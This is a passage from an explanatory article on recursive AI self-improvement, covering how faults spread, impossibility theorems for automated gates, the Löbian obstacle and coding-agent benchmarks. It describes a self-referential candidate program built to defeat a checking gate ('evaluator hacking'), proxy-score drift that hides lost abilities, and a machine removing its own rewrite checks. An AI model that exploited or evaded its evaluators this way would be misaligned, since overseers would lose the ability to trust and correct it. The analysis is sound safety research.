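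AI can also find faults that existing checks miss. RippleGUItester, built by Su and colleagues, uses language models to work out which parts of a program a change might affect, then compares the program's behaviour before and after the change. In four widely used programs, it reported 26 previously unknown bugs that had passed tests and human review. Developers fixed 16 of them and said two were intended behaviour. Checking each change took about 55 minutes and cost about six dollars.

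Finding more faults doesn't help if the repairs cause too many new ones. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) measured this for security fixes by four Claude models. Between 15% and 22% of the fixes introduced at least one new security finding, and the average was just under 0.3 new findings per fix. If every fix also removed the original weakness, repairs would still reduce the total number of faults. In the model, repairing 30% of old faults with that many new faults per fix would add only about 0.08 to g, though faults that spread in other ways would add more.

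Repairs can do more harm when an AI has no tests to guide it. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small language models to fix short competition programs without showing them test results or earlier versions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one edit at a time to programs that started out correct, each round broke 29% of the working programs and repaired only 6% of the faulty ones. If those rates stayed constant, about 17% of the programs would be correct in the long run. The model did better when it rewrote whole files that started out faulty, repairing 10% and damaging 7%. In some runs, the model endlessly made a change and then undid it.

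Wang-Lin and colleagues also made the second model edit less by altering its internal activity. It then broke none of the correct programs, but it also repaired none of the faulty ones. Both models are far weaker than the best current ones, and programmers would normally give them tests. The experiment mainly shows that telling a model to keep looking for bugs can make good code worse.

### When the author and the tester make the same mistakes

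A language model that misunderstands a task may write faulty code and then write tests that expect the faulty result. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models. They collected faulty programs that the models had written, leaving out those whose faults were easy to expose. The models' tests caught about 14% of the faults when written right after the faulty program in the same conversation, and 25% when written in a fresh conversation with only the task description.

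If those percentages were values of r, any g between 0.14 and 0.25 would lead to a cascade with the first method and a stable total with the second. Yet the usual measures of test quality barely changed, and both methods generally produced tests that ran more than 95% of the program's lines. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to check its own tests, it wrote almost twice as many, but these caught fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone. Hiding the code from the tester is an easy improvement, though even the better method missed three quarters of these deliberately difficult faults.

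A fresh conversation doesn't remove weaknesses that the author and tester share from training. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found that 14,320 tests written by four language models concentrated on normal cases and neglected error handling. Using a different model as the tester should help, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same errors, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but also become less useful for catching each other's.

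The effect on reliability can be large. With the earlier 0.1% risk of a fatal fault per change and two gates that each catch 95% of such faults, the chance of surviving 100,000 changes is about 78% if the gates miss faults independently. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second gate adds nothing and the chance stays below 1%.

Shared blind spots also make an average value of r misleading. If testers remove a third of ordinary faults in each generation but never find one kind that makes up a tenth of new faults, r averages 0.3 over new faults. With a at 10 and g at 0.1, the model then predicts a stable total of 50. But if faults cause only more faults of their own kind, the system will have more than 1,100 of the undetectable faults after 50 generations. To prevent such a buildup, r must exceed g for each kind of fault that could do serious harm.

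### How to measure r and g

None of these studies measures both r and g in a system that rewrites itself. A project's saved history can also omit errors that the AI corrected before saving, and with them most of the evidence about how well the checks work. *Between the Commits* (2026) studied a codebase written entirely by AI and found that 15 of 105 rounds of code generation introduced errors that the AI corrected before saving the change. Eight of those errors were in the tests and four were in the code itself.

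A controlled experiment could measure r and g. Researchers would start with two identical copies of a system, plant 100 known faults in one, and let both improve themselves. Unrelated new faults would be equally common in both copies on average, so after one generation the first copy should have about 100 × (1 − r + g) more faults than the second. The share of planted faults that had disappeared would give r, and the number of extra new faults per planted fault would give g. With the values used earlier, the difference after five generations would be about 33 faults if g were 0.1 and about 128 if g were 0.35. If the planted faults were easier to find than natural ones, the experiment would overestimate r.

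The researchers would also need to count faults that the system's own tests miss. One method uses two outside testers. If one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30/12, or 100. This works only if the testers search independently. If shared habits raised the overlap to 24, the estimate would fall to 50 even though the system had just as many faults.

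Short experiments could still be misleading. With a at 10 and r at 0.3, a system with g at 0.29 eventually levels off at 1,000 faults, while the number of faults in one with g at 0.31 grows without limit. After ten generations, the first has about 96 faults and the second about 105.

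## What can be proved about checking a self-rewrite

Experiments can estimate how many faults a particular gate misses. Mathematicians have asked whether any automatic gate could judge every proposed change correctly.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can check all other programs for a given kind of behaviour. Suppose the shop wants a checker that reads any payment program and answers "yes" if that program never loses a payment and "no" if it sometimes does. Rice's theorem implies that, on some programs, any such checker will answer wrongly or never finish. The same holds for any other property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't.

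A payment program could also search the whole numbers for a counterexample to some mathematical conjecture, and delete a payment if it finds one. A perfect checker could tell whether a counterexample exists just by reading the code. By putting other searches into the program, people could use the checker to find out whether any given search will ever succeed. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

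The theorem applies only to checkers that must work for every program. A programmer can still prove that the shop's old sorting routine keeps every payment, because that proof has to cover only one routine. The theorem also applies only to what a program does, not to its text, so a program can easily check whether another has more than 1,000 lines.

Yampolskiy counts Rice's theorem among the obstacles for a system that searches through arbitrary programs for a better version of itself. He adds that a program designed for a specific goal may avoid this obstacle, but its versions may still be hard to compare. If one version plays better chess and another plays better poker, it isn't obvious which is the improvement.

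*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to systems that change themselves. Preserving a safety property through the next rewrite is itself a property of behaviour, so no general procedure can decide whether a system that is safe today will still be safe after its next change.

### A candidate that defeats the gate

Moser and colleagues prove a version of this limit for gates. They treat an agent as a program, which can include a model's weights as well as its scaffold, since both are finite strings of bits. They show that no gate that always stops can be both sound (accepting only changes that raise the true score J) and complete (accepting all such changes).

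To keep the proof short, they use a very simple score. Each program receives the number 0 as its input. J is 1 if the program eventually stops and outputs 1, and J is 0 otherwise. Let the current version, p, output 0, so that J(p) = 0. A candidate is then an improvement exactly when it outputs 1. Now take a candidate q that works as follows:

1. Run the gate's code to find out whether it accepts the change from p to q.
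2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

The candidate needs its own code to carry out step 1. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Because the gate always stops, q always stops too.

| Gate's decision | Output of q | J(q) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The gate accepted a change that improves nothing, so it is unsound |
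| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate rejected a real improvement, so it is incomplete |

The candidate is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, so the gate is wrong either way. A better gate would classify this candidate correctly but fail on another one built from the better gate's own code.

The proof extends beyond the simple score to any score that depends only on what a program does, such as its success rate on a set of tasks, provided that some possible program scores higher than another. Even a gate designed to follow J exactly will misjudge some candidate, so the failure doesn't come from choosing a poor proxy score.

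Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem when the current version is fixed. Their proof adds a specific candidate that the gate misjudges. They call this the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, where a system learns to exploit its test instead of doing the task well. They also provide a version of their three main theorems that Lean can check.

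But q is a strange program, and a developer would lose little by rejecting it. A cautious gate could reject every candidate it can't analyse. It would be incomplete, but it might still accept most of the improvements people care about. The theorem doesn't measure how much progress a developer has to give up to use a sound gate.

### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

A developer might not need to know whether each candidate is an improvement. The process could continue with a search program that picked one real improvement from any list that contained one. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every list, even if it can read the code that generates the candidates. In their counterexample, the first program on the list outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other item is a copy of the current version. If the search picks the first program,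 that program is no better than the current version; otherwise, the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and, for every candidate, gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and give the more likely answer. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which can't exist.

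Hiding the gate's code gives some practical protection, because an AI that can't read the code can't build q deliberately, although q still exists. The protection weakens if the AI can learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones or from reviewers' comments. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the problem, because one program can simulate the whole group. The self-referential trick fails only if the proposals can't depend on the gate in any way, which would rule out learning from rejected changes.

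The theorems cover fully automatic gates, so a gate that consults a person falls outside them. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. This doesn't mean people can judge every program correctly, since nobody has a method for telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

### Guarantees within fixed limits

A gate with fixed limits, however, can run everything it needs to check. Suppose it counts a program as successful only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. It also considers at most B proposals and skips any that take too long to generate. This gate always finishes, and it picks only candidates that beat the current version on the time-limited score. If the B proposals include a candidate that does so and none takes too long to generate, the gate will find one.

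The self-referential candidate no longer works against this gate. To compute the gate's decision, it would have to run the gate's whole search, which includes running candidates for up to T steps each. This takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ between generations, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

Moser and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that interact with an environment. Their conditions include that the numbers of steps, actions and possible observations are finite, and that the gate can calculate the exact probabilities. The calculation can still be impractical. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ histories, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years. Developers would have to test a sample instead, which brings back the risk of accepting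 a worse version by chance.

### Drift with ten tasks

Even a gate that works perfectly within its limits can let a system get worse. In an example from Moser and colleagues' proof, an agent faces ten tasks, and the gate counts only correct answers that arrive within the time limit. The original version answers all ten correctly but too slowly, so its true score is 10 and its proxy score is 0. Each update speeds up one slow answer and makes another slow answer wrong, which raises the proxy score by one and lowers the true score by one.

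| Accepted updates | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each one raises the proxy score by a point. Breaking a slow task doesn't lower the score, since the gate already counted that task as a failure. This happens without an adversary or a program that refers to itself. The gate's records would show steady improvement while the agent lost half of its abilities.

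Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the quick test for every round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. With enough time, the original version would score 10 and the first update 9, so developers would see the loss immediately. If they ran the longer test only after every fifth update, they would discover the drop from 10 to 5 and could go back to the original. No one yet knows how fast drift can grow when the AI adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

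More time helps in this example because the time limit caused the blind spot. It wouldn't help the shop whose program keeps shortening the notes on payments, because no test covers the notes. That shop's occasional larger test would have to check more kinds of behaviour.

### The Gödel machine

A gate can still be sound if it doesn't have to be complete. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving system built on this principle. The system can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful.

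The machine runs two programs side by side, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what they know about the environment, and a utility function, which assigns a value to possible outcomes. The second program looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone would let the search continue, so the proof must account for better rewrites the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent.

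The proof must also cover the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, which is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that later rewrites might be destructive. If a new proof searcher contained a fault that would eventually ruin the machine, no correct proof could show that installing it was worthwhile. The machine can change its utility function only if the change is an improvement according to the old one. It can even remove the check on its own rewrites. Schmidhuber notes that the machine might delete its proof searcher to save time in a very simple world where repeating one action forever earns the most reward.

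But the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that any check of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. With their simple score, proving that program q is better than program p requires proving that p scores 0, which may mean proving that p never stops. No sound proof system can do this for every program that never stops.

Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this limit because, he argues, people can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. But people often adopt a change without proof because it worked well in tests. A Gödel machine could do the same only if it could prove from its axioms that the test results made the change worthwhile.

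Searching for proofs also takes time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many short proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program with 20 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁴ of the time. The machine may later speed up its searcher, but it first has to find a proof that the faster one is better.

The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. Suppose a Gödel machine kept the shop's payment records and one of its axioms wrongly stated that no two payments have the same time stamp. The machine could then prove that the faulty sorting routine was correct and install it. Hardware can fail too, and Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic version would prove only that statements hold with a certain probability.

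Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but uses tests in place of proofs.

### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

A self-improving system that relies on proofs faces a further problem when it replaces the part that does the proving. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar successors, which then approve their own, like tiles repeating across a floor. They found that the most straightforward design fails and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

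Suppose that agent A acts only when it can prove, in some proof system T, that the action is safe. It considers building agent B, which follows the same rule and uses the same proof system but is better at finding proofs. A can't check all of B's future actions in advance, because B will face situations that A hasn't foreseen. A therefore needs a general argument:

1. B will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
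2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So all of B's actions will be safe.

The second step fails. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when T can already prove X. If T could prove this for every X, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would be useless. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that applying Löb's theorem to a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Under that theorem, a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

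Löb's proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then X". Assume that T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true". The argument then goes as follows:

1. If T proves S, then T can also prove that it does so, because checking a finished proof is mechanical.
2. From S and the fact that T proves S, T can derive X. So if T proves S, then T proves X.
3. By the assumption, if T proves X, then X is true. So if T proves S, then X is true.
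4. That last statement is S itself, and T can carry out all of this reasoning, so T proves S.
5. T can confirm that it has proved S, and therefore proves X.

A can thus approve B's actions only if A can already prove that they are safe, which removes much of the benefit of building a better prover. This obstacle doesn't affect every self-change. If the shop's program proves that a new sorting routine keeps every payment, the proof is about lists of payments and doesn't require T to prove its own soundness. The obstacle arises when a system replaces its gate or its improver, which are also the parts where bugs are most dangerous according to the bug argument.

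Even if B is an ordinary program that follows the same rule as A, A can't justify building it by the obvious argument. This problem is different from the one in Rice's theorem. According to *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a comment in an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work, it has nothing to do with undecidability or with safe changes that happen to have no proof.

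### Attempts to get around the obstacle

One way out is to give A a stronger proof system than B. If A uses T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, it can trust B. But B uses only T, so it can't trust a successor that also uses T and has to build one with a weaker system. Starting A with ten such stacked assumptions only delays the problem, because each generation uses one up and none are left after ten generations. Each successor therefore has a weaker proof system than the one before, even though the process is supposed to produce better and better successors.

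*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, an online essay, argues that any agent that reasons must already believe in its own logic, and that this belief extends to proofs by other agents using the same logic. A reply objects that adding the belief creates a new system, and that an agent using it would trust the old logic but not the new system. That leads back to the problem of weaker and weaker successors.

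An agent that trusts its later versions too much can also fail. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it concludes that a later version of itself will press the button, so it waits. The later versions reason the same way, and none of them ever presses it. In the paper's logical model, simple designs either allow this mistake or can't approve obviously safe rewrites.

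Limits on time or memory removed Moser and colleagues' self-referential candidate, but they don't automatically remove the obstacle. *Math for AI safety* describes a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. The theorem can even be useful in that setting. If two copies of a program each cooperate only after proving that the other will, they do cooperate once the length limit is large enough.

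Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) used this observation to look for conditions under which an agent wouldn't prefer to modify its later self.

Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance, covering every situation it might meet. They assume that a plan's results depend only on what the agent does, not on how its code is written. For any plan that includes a self-modification, there is then an equally good plan in which the agent does the same things without modifying itself, so self-modification never offers an advantage. Demski and colleagues call this unsatisfying, because a powerful agent couldn't realistically work out its whole plan in one calculation.

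They also prove a result for an agent that decides what to do in one situation at a time. The agent knows the rule its later self will follow but not which choice that rule will produce. This is closer to the case of A and B, but the assumptions are strong. Each self-modification can change the response to only one situation. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their proofs as sketches and write that theorems of this kind have "a long way to go" before they yield significant practical advice.

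These results also leave out the faults that the bug argument is about. Demski and colleagues assume that a self-modification always works as intended, but an agent with no reason to remove its safeguards could still damage them by mistake.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes a construction that requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, rather than a full proof. It concludes that the theorems of Rice and Löb constrain recursive self-improvement without ruling it out.

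### Learning from experience instead of proof

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson, Schmidhuber and colleagues designed a system that improves itself through experience. They assume that any real system has too little knowledge, time and memory to act optimally, so its designers can expect only its best effort.

Yampolskiy reports that Nivel and Thórisson consider experiment the only tractable way for a system to program itself, because proofs of correctness are too hard. Their system starts with a small "seed" of code written by people. It builds models of its environment and of itself, uses them to make predictions, and adds or removes components depending on how well they perform. A prototype learned to converse with people in real time by observing them.

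Nivel and colleagues don't let the system rewrite the part that manages its motivations, since changing that part might allow it to break the limits set by its designers. This protects the goals as written, but the system's actions also depend on what it has learned. If a similar system ran the shop, its goal of keeping every genuine payment could remain intact while it deleted some genuine payments because a faulty model classed them as duplicates.

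Schmidhuber had earlier used a method called the success-story algorithm, which uses experience to decide which of a system's changes to itself to keep. At certain points, it undoes those that haven't been followed by a faster accumulation of reward. It judges a change by its long-term effects, including its effects on later changes, which a quick test can't measure. But a fault can survive if it doesn't affect rewards during the period measured.

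A Gödel machine rejects useful changes if it can't prove they are useful, while a system that learns from experience can accept harmful changes whose effects haven't appeared yet. A developer could combine the two approaches by requiring proofs for changes to the gate and accepting test results for changes that are easy to reverse.

### What the theorems leave open

Moser and colleagues' theorems about unlimited programs are worst-case results. They show that every universal gate fails on at least one candidate, but not how often a gate fails on the changes that an AI actually proposes. A gate that misjudges one change in a trillion is consistent with the theorems, and so is one that misjudges half of them. In the earlier model of fault growth, a cascade depends on whether old faults cause new ones faster than the system removes them, and the theorems don't determine either rate. They rule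 out a gate that never makes a mistake, but they don't show that mistakes will accumulate until the system fails. They apply equally to software written by people, which has kept improving without a universal checker.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* is more pessimistic about practical substitutes, arguing that statistical testing and time-limited inspection do little to escape the impossibility. This is correct if the aim is a guarantee about everything a system might ever do. Moser and colleagues' limited gate provides a guarantee only about behaviour within its limits. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the system could do outside them.

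Some impossibility results concern guarantees that self-improvement may not need. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that an agent with limited resources can't, in general, certify that it or its successor has general intelligence across tasks it hasn't seen. This undermines any plan that requires such a certificate at each generation. But the agent can still measure whether its successor does better on the tasks it has, and self-improvement could continue using those measurements, though relying on them risks drift.

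A developer can also avoid the universal case by restricting the possible changes. Moser and colleagues mention update languages in which the effect of every change on the score can be calculated. For example, the shop's program might be allowed to choose only among sorting routines that people have already proved correct. This would prevent it from installing a faulty routine, provided the proofs and their assumptions were right, but also from inventing a better one.

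Proofs about particular programs allow more freedom, and engineers have produced useful verified software this way. If each new sorting routine had to come with a proof, the AI could write any routine it could prove correct, and the checker would only have to confirm the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one. Each change to the code would need a new proof, but Yampolskiy suspects that proving slightly modified code safe may be easier than proving entirely new code safe, which would favour self-improvement in small steps. Moser and colleagues leave open which restrictions on updates are enough to restore which guarantees.

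## Experiments in which agents build on their own code

Several research groups have measured how often an AI's changes go wrong in practice, which the theorems about gates don't show. They had a language model extend a program and then keep building on its own work. The model stays the same in these experiments. A fault in the program can make the next change harder, but it can't make the model a worse programmer or damage the researchers' tests. The results therefore show whether faults escape detection and spread into later versions, but not what happens once they reach the improver or the gate.

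### SlopCodeBench

"Slop" is a colloquial word for the bulky, low-quality code that AI often produces. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how it builds up. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and has to extend its existing program. The files carry over but the conversation doesn't, so the agent must work out from the code what it did before.

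In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code:

1. Find exact text or simple text patterns in Python files.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Match code by its structure, using patterns with placeholders for the parts that vary.
4. Select code with more detailed rules, and fix matches automatically.
5. Add support for Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it at checkpoints 2 and 5, while one that keeps each language's code separate will have less to change. The specifications describe only the tool's commands and output, so the agent has to choose how to structure the code itself, and it never sees the tests that decide its score.

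### Measuring erosion and verbosity

A program can pass every test and still become harder to change. Orlanski and colleagues track this with two measures. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions, a function being a named block of code that does one job. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a CC of 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. They then weight each function by its number of lines:

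mass = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and eight functions with a CC of 5 and 16 lines each. The big function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, for a total of 360, so erosion is 200/360, or about 0.56. In one solution to the code-search problem, nearly all the decisions were in a single 117-line function with branches for every kind of rule.

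Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as creating a variable only to use it once.

Neither measure counts faults. A tangled function can be correct, and a tidy one can be wrong.

### Results for 15 models

None of the 15 models passed every test at every checkpoint of even one problem. The best rates depend on which tests count:

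| Score | Tests the program must pass | Best model | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All tests for this checkpoint and all earlier ones | GPT-5.5 | 14.8% |
| Isolated | All tests written for this checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | 28.1% |
| Core | Only tests of behaviour that this checkpoint's specification states or shows | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% |

The strict score counts an early mistake again at every later checkpoint until it is fixed. Suppose the search tool reports the wrong column for matches in JavaScript files at checkpoint 2, and the agent never notices. Tests from earlier checkpoints are rerun as regression tests, so the tool fails the same test at checkpoints 3, 4 and 5. Even if everything else works, it passes only one checkpoint out of five. Its isolated score, which excludes regression tests, would be four out of five.

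GPT-5.5 passed 29 of 196 checkpoints by the strict score and 55 by the isolated score. So in 26 cases only old tests failed, while in the other 141 failures the program failed at least one test of the new work. Repeated counting therefore explains a minority of the failures. The isolated score is an imperfect correction because it ignores real regressions, and an old fault can still lower it if a new feature relies on the faulty code.

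Performance also fell as the problems went on. Across all runs, agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints but only 35.5% of last ones, and the average cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Some of this decline may be due to later checkpoints being harder rather than to the agents' earlier code. Orlanski and colleagues didn't have agents attempt the late checkpoints starting from good code, which would have separated the two explanations.

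### Agents' code compared with people's

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally write one shared routine. In *agent copy pasta*, a post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski called agents "exceptionally lazy" in how they extend their programs.

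For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects at up to 30 points in each project's history:

| | Human projects | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.002 | 0.014 |

Human code deteriorates too, with erosion rising in 53% of the projects that had enough history to measure. The difference in average erosion between agent and human code is large, for hobby projects as well as famous ones. The difference in how fast erosion rises is harder to interpret, because an agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a substantial feature to a small program, while a human step may cover months of work on a large one. The sample also includes only projects that people still maintain, so it leaves out many that became too messy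 to continue.

### Better prompts and their limits

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as giant functions and needless checks, and the other told the agent to plan before writing code. With the list, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But in most cases the code started out better and then deteriorated about as fast as before. GPT-5.4's code instead improved over the course of the problems when it had the list.

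The cleaner code didn't work better. GPT-5.5's strict rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the list and to 8.2% with planning. More generally, erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02). Program length was a somewhat better predictor (−0.21). Erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17). So the rise in erosion is evidence that agents' code becomes untidy and perhaps more expensive to extend, but not that it accumulates faults.

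### A chain of 98 tasks

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents perform when building on a project's real code and on their own, a comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks. It turns the development histories of seven open-source projects into 98 tasks, called milestones, each of which adds a coherent piece of functionality. Scores were above 80% when agents started every milestone from the project's real code, but no agent scored higher than 38% when it started from the code it had produced at earlier milestones. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%.

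Because the milestones were the same, harder tasks can't explain the gap. It must come from what the agents had done earlier.

These scores aren't pass rates, although other researchers have described them that way. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues compute

recall = tests fixed ÷ tests that the milestone should fix

precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

and combine them with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. An average milestone has 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that already pass and should keep passing. If an agent fixes 12 of the 17 and breaks 12 of the others, recall is 71%, precision is 52% and the score is 60%, even though 99.8% of the old tests still pass. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that most of the software has stopped working. By the stricter standard of passing all the tests, the best agent completed 13% of milestones.

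Agents added new features at a nearly constant rate, but regressions accumulated faster than the agents fixed them, which Deng and colleagues call a "snowball effect". The researchers followed each test that Claude Opus 4.6 broke until the agent repaired it or the run ended. In later stages, a growing share of the problems were failures inherited from earlier milestones and tests that could no longer run. Agents rarely completed a milestone that depended on many others.

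This supports the premise that later versions build on faulty parts. It gives less support to the prediction that self-improvement would stop, because the agents kept adding features to damaged code. However, bugs in that code could not have impaired the agents' ability to program, which depended on the model's weights and not on the software they were editing.

Agents did worst when they edited the same files repeatedly without running tests. The agents with the best scores tested moderately often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tested very often and still scored low. This pattern comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't prove that more testing would have helped any one of them.

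### Security flaws over repeated edits

A program can also get worse when an AI repeatedly "improves" it without any new requirements. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten short C and Java programs that they had checked for security flaws. They asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times, feeding each result into the next request. They did this with four kinds of request, which produced 40 chains and 400 new versions. No person reviewed or corrected the code between rounds.

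The average version had 2.1 security flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The kind of request made a large difference:

| What the request asked for | Distinct flaws found in ten chains |
|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Speed or lower memory use | 124 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 |
| Better security | 38 |

In one chain, the researchers asked for a faster version of a safe routine for allocating memory. GPT-4o removed the routine's bounds checks in the first round. By the seventh, it had added a custom memory system that could keep using memory the program had already released. Removing bounds checks saves time, so the first change would have passed a gate that measured only speed.

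When prompts asked for better security, the program became more secure overall in 27% of rounds, mostly in the first three, when GPT-4o added missing checks and fixed obvious mistakes. Later it tended to add needless layers of encryption or write its own versions of standard security routines, which introduced subtler flaws. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar problem from 96 chains of edits by GPT-4o. Even with prompts that explicitly asked for stronger security, the rate of degradation was 28.6%. The paper attributes this to a drift away from the security requirements while the model pursues other goals.

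Both experiments used a model from 2024. Shukla and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case and recommend that a person review the code after at most three rounds.

### Models that see their own mistakes

In these coding studies, it is hard to tell whether old faults cause new ones or both come from a difficult task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated these explanations by planting errors, though in a much simpler task than programming. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models almost always got the first step right, but even the best of the first group tested had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

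The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They scored each step by whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer count as wrong. The more errors they planted, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because language models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, so a model may continue a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

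Larger models handled long conversations better, but they were still prone to self-conditioning. The effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the planted history was all correct or all wrong. Training that rewards success could explain this, or the models might give less weight to their earlier answers. Removing the old answers from the conversation helped models without thinking.

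This is the clearest evidence here that errors can cause further errors, and that a change in training or set-up can prevent this. It covers only errors that spread through the model's own conversation. SlopCodeBench clears the conversation at each checkpoint, so errors in old conversations can't explain a decline from one checkpoint to the next, although the agent still reads its old code.

### Escalation or steady decay?

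If the bug argument is right, each round should add more faults than the one before. Shukla and colleagues write that flaws appeared at a higher rate in later rounds, but judging by their averages, growth seems to have slowed. The count rose by about 0.7 flaws per round from the first two rounds to the middle of the experiment, and by about 0.4 per round from there to the last three. They found 387 distinct flaws, or almost ten per chain, but the average version in the last rounds had only 6.2. Roughly a third of the flaws must therefore have disappeared, probably because GPT-4o rewrote the code that contained them. Under the earlier model of fault growth, this looks more like a total that is levelling off than a cascade, though ten rounds are too few to be sure.

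Deng and colleagues describe the running total of an agent's scores with the curve

y = a(1 − e^(−bx))

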